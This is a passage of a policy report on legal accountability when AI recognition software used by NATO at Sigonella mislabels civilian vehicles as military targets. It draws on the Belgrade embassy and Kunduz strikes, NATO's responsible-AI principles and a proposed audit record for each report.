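They could not take NATO to the European Court of Human Rights either, because NATO is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states. In Serbia, which is outside the alliance, the children of General Nebojša Pavković have asked a Belgrade court to consider NATO's civil liability for its use of depleted uranium in 1999, according to Kosovo Online's *Through the Pavkovic heirs' lawsuit we will seek to lift NATO's immunity*. That case is about munitions, but a ruling against immunity could encourage people with other claims from NATO operations.

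Under NATO's Status of Forces Agreement, the host country handles claims for damage on its territory and shares the cost with the countries that sent the forces. Somebody whose greenhouse in Sicily was destroyed by a crashing Phoenix would therefore be in a much better position than the families of people killed in a bombing elsewhere, whom the agreement's claims procedure would not help.

### The duty to check a target

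Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rule on mistaken targets. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the treaty, but lawyers widely regard the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

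Many NATO members interpret "feasible" as whatever is practicable in the circumstances at the time. An officer with an hour to spare and access to a satellite photograph should probably look at it before bombing the vehicles, but one whose troops are already under fire may not be able to.

An analyst's approval of a machine flag counts as a check only if the analyst had time to examine the image. Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, cites an extreme example from Gaza, where Israeli forces used a system called Lavender to propose people as targets. In Bo (2025), *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, an Israeli source describes spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was male. If the staff could have taken longer, it would be difficult to say they did everything feasible to verify the target.

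It is less clear whether Article 57 applies to the analysts at Sigonella. An analyst who writes a general report on traffic near a border neither plans nor decides on an attack, but one who prepares a file on a particular target arguably helps to plan one. The analyst's legal duty therefore depends partly on what the report is for, even though the same recognition software could produce the same wrong label in both cases.

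A state breaks the duty to verify if its forces leave out a check they could have made, even if none of its officers intended harm. This is the main reason the state is a more likely defendant than any individual.

### When would a mistake be a war crime?

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally attack civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly out of proportion to the expected military advantage. An officer who sincerely mistakes a bus for a tank commits neither crime. Most NATO members have joined the court, but the United States has not.

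The case is harder if a commander knows that half of the approved tank flags are wrong but attacks anyway without looking for a second source. The commander has taken a serious risk with civilians' lives and may well have broken the duty to verify. On a strict reading of intent, however, the commander was still trying to hit tanks.

Bo expects legal responsibility to depend more on which risks a person knew about and could understand. She also expects more cases to concern failures to act, such as not stopping an attack, because people working with AI will often be supervising it. Courts have yet to test these ideas. When her article appeared in 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving an AI targeting system.

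She identifies two further difficulties for prosecutors. They must establish who carried out the prohibited act when software selected the target, an analyst approved it and an officer ordered the attack. They must also show that an earlier decision caused the deaths, which depends largely on whether the outcome was foreseeable. Errors at long range were foreseeable if a programmer left long-range images out of the tests. But if nobody can work out why the network classified these buses as tanks, it may be impossible to trace the error to anyone's decision.

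Failures elsewhere in the system can also cause an analyst's mistake. Bo cites the idea of a "forced error", a human error that earlier failures made inevitable. A prosecutor who looks only at the last person to approve the label could miss those failures.

Kevin Jon Heller, the legal scholar to whom Bo is replying, objects that the criminal law already excuses honest mistakes. A soldier who attacks a vehicle after honestly mistaking it for an enemy tank commits no crime, whether or not a machine was involved. Heller therefore thinks that any accountability gap created by autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the existing one. This test is reasonable but difficult to apply because, as Bo points out, there are few statistics on how often people misidentify targets. She also argues that calling something a mistake can hide failures that an organisation could have prevented.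 Her argument is a good reason to investigate more widely, but it does not establish that any particular person committed a crime.

Command responsibility does not solve this problem. Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol require commanders to prevent and punish violations by their subordinates. But a commander can be criminally responsible under this rule only if a subordinate has committed a crime. An analyst's honest mistake usually isn't a crime, and the software isn't a subordinate whom the commander could punish.

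### The companies

Terma could be liable to its customer under the contract, but the liability terms are not public. Defence contracts often limit how much the supplier must pay. A buyer that has tested and accepted software may also find it hard to complain later about a weakness the tests should have revealed. If NATO won such a case, the money would go to NATO and not to the families, who have no contract with Terma.

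The families might try product liability instead. EU law can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software alone was a product. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, explicitly includes software and AI systems. It covers only those that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, which excludes Terma's 2019 installation at Sigonella.

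Under the new directive, a person or organisation that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service can also count as a manufacturer. NATO staff who retrained Terma's model might therefore take on some of the company's legal position for later versions, though NATO would still have its immunity.

Even under the new rules, the families would have to show that the software was defective, not just that it made a mistake. They would also have to show that the defect caused the deaths, even though an analyst approved the label and an officer ordered the attack. If the bombing happened outside the EU, the court would first have to decide which country's law applied.

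Terma might also argue that the harm came from information rather than from a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing bad medical advice about horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product. The comparison is imperfect, since an editor wrote or approved the newspaper's advice, while Terma's software produces its own output. But the ruling shows that the families could lose before anyone examined how well the software recognised buses.

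American contractors have additional protection in American courts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a father sued the maker of a military helicopter after his son drowned in a crash. He argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The US Supreme Court created a defence that applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that only the contractor knew of. This defence is for suppliers to the US government, so it might not protect Northrop Grumman over equipment that a NATO agency ordered.

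A second American case is closer to a misidentification by software. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner that the Vincennes shot down sued the United States and companies that had supplied the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1992, holding that the suppliers owed no duty of care to people American forces fired on in combat, even if the forces had mistaken them for an enemy. If a court applied the same reasoning to recognition software, families suing the supplier over a mistaken strike would lose, however badly the company had tested the software.

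### Does the software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that it develops or acquires and decide whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies to states that have joined the treaty, so it does not apply to NATO as an organisation. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

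The argument against reviewing Terma's software is that the software cannot hurt anyone. The Phoenix carries no weapons, and armies do not usually review binoculars or maps, even though soldiers use both to find targets. If every tool that informed an attack counted as a means of warfare, lawyers would also have to review ordinary databases and messaging systems.

On the other hand, the treaty lists "means or method of warfare" separately from weapons, which suggests that it covers more than munitions. Unlike binoculars, recognition software proposes to a commander what a vehicle is. If the software has no class for ambulances, or often mistakes buses for tanks at long range, a lawful weapon may hit an unlawful target. A review could find such faults before anyone relied on the software.

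The argument for a review is stronger if the software regularly supplies target lists than if analysts use it only to decide which images to open first. NATO can change how it uses the software without changing the software, so it would be sensible for member states to review the intended use when they acquire it, and to repeat the review if its output starts to feed into targeting. Neither NATO nor Terma has published a legal review of the Sigonella system, but states generally keep such reviews secret.

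Bo notes a suggestion that the officials who carry out a review might also be criminally responsible if they seriously failed in this task. A court would first have to treat Article 36 as a duty on individuals as well as states, and then connect the poor review to a particular crime.

General AI laws provide little help. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also leaves out national defence. Italy, where the Phoenixes are based, excludes its armed forces' defence work from its 2025 AI law, and South Korea's AI law exempts systems used only for defence. If a company sold the same recognition software to a civilian coastguard, the EU's rules could apply to that use. The laws of war still apply to the military version, but they do not require a company to register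 it or publish its error rate.

### Belgrade, 7 May 1999

During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Dumbaugh (2000), in *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, counts three dead and 27 wounded. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away.

The CIA had proposed the target. Its director, George Tenet, explained the error to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). An intelligence officer had the target's street address but no exact coordinates. None of the three maps the officer used showed the target building or the embassy's current location. The officer then estimated the position with a land navigation technique that is too imprecise for choosing where to drop a bomb.

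CIA staff discussed the target at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file they sent on contained no warning that the target's location was uncertain. Military reviewers compared the coordinates with a database that contained the same mistake. Other databases should have shown that the embassy was there, but they still listed the address it had left in 1996, some four miles away. Some American officials knew the new location, but nobody consulted them.

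One intelligence officer became suspicious and, three days before the attack, telephoned the task force in Naples to say that the supply agency was probably a block away. The officer then found further evidence but left for a training course without passing it on. By the time the officer called again, the bomber was on its way, and staff in Europe thought the building was still a legitimate target.

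Tenet told Congress that he had ultimate responsibility for the intelligence failure. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, also accepted responsibility at the hearing. It also reported that the supply agency was the only target the CIA selected in the campaign. In a message to staff that the CIA (1999) has since released, Tenet pointed out that the Pentagon's checks had failed too.

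Eleven months after the bombing, the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee and gave six others warnings or letters of reprimand. *CIA-Embassy* (Swan, 2000) reports that their punishment included a year without a pay rise or promotion. A lawyer for one of them called them scapegoats for the failure of a system. The lawyer had a point about the databases, but the missing warning in the target file was also a failure by particular people. China rejected the American explanation and continued to demand punishment for those responsible.

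The United States paid 4.5 million dollars for the dead and wounded and agreed to pay another 28 million for the embassy. It called the first sum a "voluntary humanitarian payment" to avoid admitting legal liability. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Pay $4.5 Million for Bombing of Chinese Embassy in Yugoslavia*, officials also worried about encouraging similar claims. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes both sums as compensation. China in turn agreed to pay 2.87 million dollars for the damage rioters did to American diplomatic buildings.

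Nobody was prosecuted. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY, recommended against opening an investigation. It concluded that the aircrew were not responsible because they had been given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had misinformed them. These conclusions deserve some caution, because the committee relied mainly on public documents, generally assumed that NATO's statements were honest and did not interview the people involved. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about specific incidents, NATO replied only in general terms.

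### Kunduz, 4 September 2009

In Afghanistan, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which then got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River. The fighters invited villagers to take some of the fuel. A German officer, identified in court documents as Colonel K., ordered an air strike on the tankers. The bombs killed fighters and civilians, including two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged twelve and eight. Nobody has established how many people died. A German parliamentary inquiry found estimates ranging from 14 to 142.

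The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes what the colonel knew. Video from an aircraft showed the tankers, several vehicles and many people. An informant said all of them were insurgents. The colonel's staff called the informant at least seven times, and each time the informant said there were no civilians. It was the middle of the night, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away and the informant had been reliable a few days earlier.

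All seven calls were to the same informant, so they were not independent checks. German prosecutors gave weight to the fact that the informant's account matched the video, but the video could not confirm whether the people were fighters or civilians, which mattered most. The fighters dressed like civilians, and a pilot could not tell them apart. UN investigators, who counted 74 civilian deaths, thought it should have been apparent that many civilians were nearby.

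The colonel had also told NATO headquarters that his troops were in contact with the enemy. This was not literally true, but he could not get the aircraft otherwise. The American pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd. He refused, though he chose smaller bombs than the pilots recommended.

Germany's federal prosecutor investigated the colonel and a sergeant who had assisted him, but closed the case in April 2010. The prosecutor found that the colonel had not expected civilian casualties and so lacked the necessary intent. The prosecutor also judged the strike lawful, because the colonel had no reason to suspect that civilians were there and no time for further checks. A breach of NATO's own rules of engagement would not have made the strike unlawful, since those rules protected civilians more strictly than the law did.

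The parliamentary inquiry was more critical than the prosecutor. It found that the colonel had made procedural mistakes, partly violated the rules of engagement, and should not have ordered the strike. But it also called his decision understandable, because he had acted to the best of his knowledge and to protect his soldiers. The inquiry and the prosecutor could reach different conclusions because an order can be a mistake under NATO's rules without being a crime.

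Hanan and another relative sued Germany for compensation and lost. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that individuals could not claim damages from the state directly under the laws of war. It added that German law on state liability did not cover foreigners harmed by German forces in an armed conflict abroad, and that in any case the colonel had not culpably broken the rules. The court left open whether people could sue Germany at all for operations under NATO command. Germany did pay 5,000 dollars each to the families of 91 dead people and to eleven injured people, as a gesture and without accepting a legal duty.

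Hanan also complained to Strasbourg that Germany had not investigated the deaths properly. The judges agreed that Germany had a duty to investigate, partly because it alone could prosecute its soldiers for serious crimes in Afghanistan. But they ruled unanimously that its investigation had been good enough, according to the press release in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). They did not decide whether the strike itself had been lawful, because the case was about the investigation. In *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021), the human rights organisation ECCHR said it was disappointed by the result but considered the duty to investigate important for future military operations abroad.

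### What would a machine flag change?

Suppose software caused the misidentification in a case like these. The software marks buses as tanks in a Phoenix image, an analyst at Sigonella approves the marks, and NATO passes the report to a member state, which bombs the buses. The last column of the table is a prediction based on the rules and cases above.

| Question | Belgrade | Kunduz | Approved machine flag |
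|---|---|---|---|
| Who misidentified the target? | A CIA officer | An informant, whom the colonel believed | Recognition software and a NATO analyst |
| Who answered for the attack? | The United States, mainly to China | Germany, to its own courts and Strasbourg | The state that attacked |
| Who could punish the staff involved? | The CIA | Germany | The analyst's home country and the attacking state, each for its own staff |
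| Did anyone face a criminal trial? | No | No, though prosecutors investigated two soldiers | Probably not |
| Who paid the victims? | The United States, without admitting liability | Germany, without admitting liability | Probably the attacking state, on the same terms |
| Could a company be liable? | No company had a significant role | No company had a significant role | Possibly the developer, but it would have strong defences |

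The attacking state would still have to verify the target, and it could not excuse a failure to do so by saying that the report came from NATO. It might have a good defence if it had compared the report with another source and found no reason for doubt.

The biggest difference from Belgrade is that NATO would have made the original mistake. In Belgrade, the same government supplied the wrong target, dropped the bombs and paid the victims. Here, the attacking state could blame NATO's report, and NATO could reply that it did not order the attack. China could put pressure on Washington in 1999, but a small country or an individual family would have much less influence over an alliance with immunity. The sums already paid suggest that such influence matters. The Belgrade payment averaged 150,000 dollars for each person killed or wounded, 30 times what Germany paid per person after Kunduz, and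 no court set either amount.

The officer who ordered the attack would probably still avoid prosecution. The ICTY committee's reasoning could excuse a senior leader in another organisation who received wrong information from Sigonella. The German prosecutor's reasoning would give less protection if the officer knew that the software was unreliable. Colonel K. could say that his informant had recently been right, but an officer who had seen tests in which the software often mistook buses for tanks at that distance would have had reason for doubt. If the report did not mention the software, the officer's position would be much closer to the colonel's.

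The analyst might come from a third country. Under NATO's Status of Forces Agreement, that country normally has the first right to prosecute its staff for offences committed on official duty in Italy. German prosecutors could therefore take up a German analyst's mistake even if another country had bombed the buses. It is uncertain whether the Hanan judgment would require Germany to investigate, because that case concerned the officer who ordered the attack, not somebody who supplied intelligence for it.

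Terma would be a new potential defendant, but adding a defendant does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible. Holland Michel uses the term "accountability surface" for the extent to which people in a military can be held accountable for harm. He suggests asking whether a technology would increase or reduce it, even if the technology only alerts people to objects and people carry out the attack. In the bus case, the software would probably reduce it. The officer could rely on the analyst's approval, the analyst on the software's score, and Terma on NATO's acceptance of the product. An investigator would have to establish which of them had a reason to doubt the label, and the evidence would be divided among two governments, NATO and a private company.

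## What rules and records would keep responsibility traceable?

If software at Sigonella mistook buses for tanks, investigators would need to know which version was running, what the analyst saw and who had approved the software for that kind of image. NATO has adopted principles that call for most of this information, but it has not published a standard for recording it. A short record made with each report would provide much of what investigators need, as long as it also covered decisions made years earlier.

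### NATO's six principles

NATO's first AI strategy, which defence ministers endorsed in October 2021, contains six "principles of responsible use", and the 2024 revision kept them. They apply to every type of AI, including software that analyses radar images as well as software in weapons. NATO gives each principle only a sentence or two, and the last column of this table is an interpretation of what each would require at Sigonella.

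| Principle | What NATO commits to | What it would require of the recognition software |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI that complies with national and international law | Lawyers check the intended use and the list of vehicle classes |
| Responsibility and accountability | Appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility | A named person answers for the training images, the threshold and each new version |
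| Explainability and traceability | AI that people can appropriately understand and review | An investigator can find out which version produced a label, and from which image |
| Reliability | Well-defined uses, and testing for those uses throughout the system's life | The force lists the distances, viewing angles and terrain for which it has test results |
| Governability | People can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off | Someone samples the output regularly, and the commander can stop using the software |
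| Bias mitigation | Steps to minimise unintended bias in software and data | Testers compare error rates between vehicle types and between regions |

The reliability principle would probably make the most difference. At long range the Phoenix's sensors view the ground at an angle of only a few degrees, and recognition software can fail badly at angles missing from its training images. If the force had to list the angles at which it had tested the software, investigators could later trace a decision to use it at any other angle to the person who made it.

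The principle of responsibility is vaguer, because it requires a responsible human without indicating which one. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) draws on a similar British principle, under which humans are ultimately responsible because AI cannot be morally accountable. That rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle whether the analyst or the officer who set the threshold is responsible. NATO's revised strategy lists accountability when people and machines work together among the issues that still need attention. Müller and colleagues note that the 2021 summary refers throughout to developing and using AI, but mentions integration only in connection with making systems work together. The summary therefore doesn't clearly cover the people who decide how a score appears on an analyst's screen.

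NATO describes bias mainly as unfair treatment of people based on traits such as gender or ethnicity. For radar images of vehicles, a more likely problem is that the training images come from only a few places, so the software makes more mistakes elsewhere. Civilians would face more risk in a region whose buses never appeared in those images.

The principles are a political commitment, not a treaty. According to NATO's summary, they leave existing legal obligations unchanged and serve as a baseline for allies, some of which have their own principles. The summary sets no penalty for ignoring them. The principles came after the software at Sigonella had passed its formal verification, which it had done by 2019. They would still apply to any later version, because they cover a system's whole life.

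A political commitment depends on the members' interest in keeping it. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that the United States has dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy and now prioritises speed. European allies had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from America would follow the shared principles. ICDS wants Europe to build its own military AI, so it has a reason to stress the split, but the point matters for a force whose aircraft come from an American company.

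### What became of the certification standard

In October 2022 NATO set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member country, to turn the principles into practical tools. Its main product was to be a certification standard, which NATO (2022) calls a "process standard". This suggests that it would certify how a team built and checked a system rather than whether the system reached a particular error rate. NATO's own bodies, presumably including the force at Sigonella and the procurement agency NSPA, would have to comply with the standard "once issued". Member countries could choose whether to use it. Project owners were also to assess their own compliance with the principles periodically.

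The board began work on the standard in February 2023 and expected to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). It probably missed that date. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a web page updated on 30 November 2026, lists the first meeting in its timeline but not a finished standard. The board still exists and may have completed a version for internal use, but an outside investigator could not compare the Sigonella software with that version.

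NATO has made more progress on related tools. It approved a public version of its Data Quality Framework in August 2025 (NATO, 2025), and a test range in Latvia began its first campaign for testing uncrewed systems in March 2026. Neither provides a certificate for a recognition model. The allies agreed in 2025 to bring new technology into their armed forces within 24 months, but the standard has already taken almost twice that long. In a 2024 presentation, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, Mimi Nguyen, an adviser at NATO headquarters, listed as one of the main challenges that technology was developing faster than the rules for it.

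NATO could build on the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the Pentagon had published or was preparing versions for various users, including foreign allies. CSIAC's *The DoDs Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024) lists two kinds of document that would be useful at Sigonella: data cards, which describe where the training data came from, and model cards, which describe what a model is for and where it fails. Because American policy has changed, it is uncertain how much more help Washington will provide.

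### Two models and one commander

Major General Lynch's hypothetical case shows how two allies' models can produce conflicting reports when the allies have no common documents. Each ally has its own training images, labelling conventions and analytical priorities.

The reports might contradict each other even if both models work perfectly. Suppose one country labels every tracked armoured vehicle a "tank", while the other uses the word only for main battle tanks. A tracked armoured troop carrier would then be a tank only in the first report. Or suppose both models give an object a 70% score for "tank", but one country reports anything that scores above 60% and the other only what scores above 85%. The object would then appear as a tank only in the first report.

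In other cases, one model is wrong. If the first country trained its model on open ground and the second included woodland, the commander has a reason to prefer the second model's answer about a vehicle among trees. A commander who doesn't know what each model was trained on may trust the larger ally or the higher score instead.

Lynch's three demands would help with these cases. According to Breaking Defense, he wants countries to agree on standards for how they train and document models, how they attribute AI-made products, and which confidence thresholds are usable in which context. Documentation would reveal the two meanings of "tank". Attribution means marking a product with its origin, as the American agency NGA does with its "machine-generated" label, though the label would need to include the model and version to settle a dispute. Common thresholds would help only if both models'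 scores were calibrated.

Military Times reported that Lynch wanted one common AI model for the whole alliance, but Breaking Defense quotes him as asking for "common AI model documentation". The direct quotation is more reliable, and common documentation would let allies keep different models.

Secrecy is the obvious objection to keeping such records. A country's training images could reveal how good its radar is and which vehicles it has photographed. A list of the conditions in which a model fails would show an enemy where to hide. Zoldi notes that NATO's members also have 32 classification systems between them.

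But a commander's staff could compare two models without the images, using a page that states the vehicle classes, the range of viewing angles, the types of terrain and the test results. Only people with clearance need to see that page. An ally might still exaggerate how good its model is, so NATO could have a test centre run each country's model on a secret set of images and release only the results. According to SpaceNews, NGA's pilot scheme for accrediting models similarly aims to evaluate them all by one consistent method. Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* proposes shared cloud systems in which allies keep ownership of their data, with technical measures that others can verify.

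Personal trust can also overcome secrecy, but it leaves fewer records for an investigator. Lynch recalled that in February 2022, at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, approvals that should have taken weeks took days because the people involved knew each other. That speed was valuable in a crisis, but if officers agree by telephone to accept another country's detections, somebody should write down afterwards who agreed and what they knew about the model.

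### Duties from requirement to retirement

A NATO research group spent four years studying how people can keep control of military AI. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, draw on its work. The group's working description of human control is the ability to make informed choices in time to influence a system, either to achieve something or to prevent harm. Control depends on six things, each of which a person can have to a greater or lesser degree:

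- freedom to choose among the possible actions
- the ability to change what the system does
- enough time to decide and act
- enough understanding of the situation
- enough understanding of the system
- the ability to predict how the system will behave.

These six things overlap with the conditions for blame. An analyst without time or a real choice may not meet the freedom condition, and one who cannot understand or predict the software may not meet the knowledge condition. An organisation that measures them before a mistake happens also collects evidence about who could fairly be blamed for it.

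The duties begin when the buyer writes the requirements. The research group drafted sample requirements with some terms in brackets, which the buyer has to replace with something testable. One requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and act. For Sigonella, NSPA might require that an analyst can check a flag within two minutes and reject at least 90% of false ones. If the agency leaves the brackets as they are, the supplier can't fail the test, and nobody can later establish whether analysts had enough time.

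The developer has to choose training images that suit the intended use and design a screen that people can understand. Testers should test the analysts and the software together, across the full range of intended conditions, and test again when engineers connect the software to other systems. Under this rule, Leonardo's work to connect Terma's software to the operations centre would require a new test, even if Terma did not change the model.

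Before a mission, the force trains its people in what the software can and can't do and sets limits on where they may use it. Boardman and McNeish's tasks during operations include recording who is accountable for the AI's effects. They also want the model retested quickly whenever somebody retrains it. Afterwards, the force reviews how people used the software and gives them a way to report concerns.

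Such reviews matter most after retraining or in a new environment. For example, if the Phoenixes' software had learned mainly from images of drier, less wooded country, its old test results might not apply to the first flights from Norway and Finland in 2026, even though the model was unchanged.

The group's life cycle ends with this review and has no stage for retirement. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit written with 49 specialists, uses an engineering standards body's nine-stage model, which ends with "review, reuse, and/or retire". This last stage matters because questions about responsibility can arise long after a system has gone. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the Kunduz investigation more than eleven years after the strike. If the force deletes an old model when it installs a new one, nobody can rerun the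 old model on the image that caused the mistake. Whoever retires a version should keep a working copy with its test results and name the office that will answer questions about it. Naming only an agency is not enough, because the agency may close, as NAGSMA did.

All of this is research advice, which NATO's members can ignore. The group's final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (NATO Science and Technology Organization, December 2025), identifies 17 possible methods for keeping control, from design guidelines to measurements, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. The main reason to take the advice seriously is that final approval can be an empty formality. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental" and that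 attention to the last step distracts from earlier ones, such as preparing the data.

### The record of one vehicle report

Suppose a Phoenix takes an image of a bus beside a wood 200 kilometres away. The software labels it a tank, an analyst agrees, and a brigade changes its route because of the report. The record below is invented, but the force could collect every entry in it.

| Entry | Example | Question it would help to answer |
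|---|---|---|
| Image and viewing angle | Stored image, taken at 4° | Could a competent analyst have recognised the bus? |
| Model version | Version 3.2, with the name of the officer who approved it | Who put this version into service, and did anyone test it first? |
| Training-data statement | Angles of 15° to 60°, open ground only | Should somebody have expected a mistake here? |
| Score | 86% tank, 14% bus | Did the screen give the analyst a misleading number? |
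| Threshold | 80%, with the name of whoever set it and the reason | Who decided how many false alarms to accept? |
| Analyst's judgement before seeing the label | "Large vehicle, type unclear" | Did the analyst have doubts? |
| Analyst's judgement afterwards | "Tank" | Did the software change the analyst's mind? |
| Time spent | 26 seconds, with 110 flags waiting | Did the analyst have a fair chance to check? |
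| Overrides | None for this flag; analysts rejected 2 of the last 100 | Were analysts really free to reject labels? |
| Recipient and wording | Brigade headquarters: "one tank", with no mention of software | What did the commander know about the source? |

With the whole record, an investigator would see that the analyst was unsure, had 26 seconds and changed "type unclear" to "tank" after seeing the score. An investigator who saw only the approval would blame the analyst. The training-data statement doesn't cover the angle or the wood. The investigator should therefore first question whoever allowed the software to process long-range images, then whoever let the queue grow so long. The analyst still has to explain why the report left out the doubt.

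A different entry in the records could point to a different person. If the analyst had spent ten minutes on the image with a clear satellite photograph of the bus on the next screen, the analyst would be the main candidate for blame. If the analyst had rejected the label and a supervisor had restored it, the main candidate would be the supervisor. If the report had read "possible tank" and someone at the brigade had shortened it to "tank", the wording error would have occurred outside Sigonella.

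Log entries are evidence of what people did and knew, but they are not enough to judge whether a choice was wrong. For example, the right threshold depends on the mission, so the record should include why a threshold was chosen as well as its value.

The analyst's first judgement is useful only if the system locks it before displaying the software's label. Otherwise a busy analyst could read the label and then enter a judgement that matches it. If the software misses a tank, there is no report and so no judgement to lock. To trace misses as well as false alarms, the force would also have to keep the scores below the threshold and a list of the images that nobody opened.

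### What could go wrong with the record

An explanation generated by the software can look convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Some people would add such explanations to the records, for example a highlight on the part of the image that supposedly led to the label "tank". Nguyen's presentation described AI as "still a black box". In Shaya's experiments, networks could often identify a vehicle from the surrounding grass alone. If a network relied on the grass, a highlight on the hull would hide this from an investigator.

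Storing the image and the exact model version is better than relying on an account of what the model did, because investigators can then run experiments. If the model mistook a bus for a tank, they can blank out the bus and run the model again. If it still outputs "tank", it must be able to produce that label from the ground alone. They can also blank out the ground, or insert the bus into a different scene. These tests are imperfect, since a blanked-out image is unlike anything in normal use, but they examine the model's behaviour directly.

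Analysts may object that records slow them down. A NATO Science and Technology Organization report on a symposium about human control raised concern about human factors becoming "the first victim of speed (again)". The delay need not be long, because software can fill in eight of the ten entries, leaving the analyst to enter only the two judgements. If that took ten seconds for each of the 136 flags in the earlier example, it would add about 23 minutes, or 8%, to four and a half hours of checking. Staff with only 72 seconds per targeting decision would find ten seconds much harder to spare. In an emergency, the force could send a warning at once, mark it "unchecked" and complete the record afterwards.

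A more serious danger is that the records could protect the institution instead of showing what happened. The system could log the analyst's work to the second, while the minutes gave only one line to the choice of threshold. The most detailed evidence would then concern the person with the least power. A box marked "I have checked this image" would be worse still, because an analyst with 26 seconds would have to tick it, and everyone else could then use the tick to avoid blame. NATO's plan for project owners to assess themselves has a related weakness, since owners have an interest in finding that their projects comply.

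Officials who set thresholds, choose training images or approve versions should sign their decisions and give reasons, including the alternatives they rejected. Analysts should be able to read their own entries and add comments. A body outside the force should hold a copy of the records that nobody at Sigonella can alter, and regularly compare a sample of approved labels with better evidence, such as satellite photographs. If analysts approved 98 of the last 100 flags and the sample shows that 30 of the 100 were wrong, their approvals are not working as a check, even if the records are complete.

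The force already accepts this kind of outside control for its aircraft. When someone reports a serious fault in a Phoenix, everyone involved has deadlines to meet, and only the Italian airworthiness authority can close the case. NATO has published no equivalent procedure for a wrong label. It could create one without revealing secrets by having inspectors with security clearance handle the cases and publishing only how many errors they found, how many cases they closed and how long each case took.
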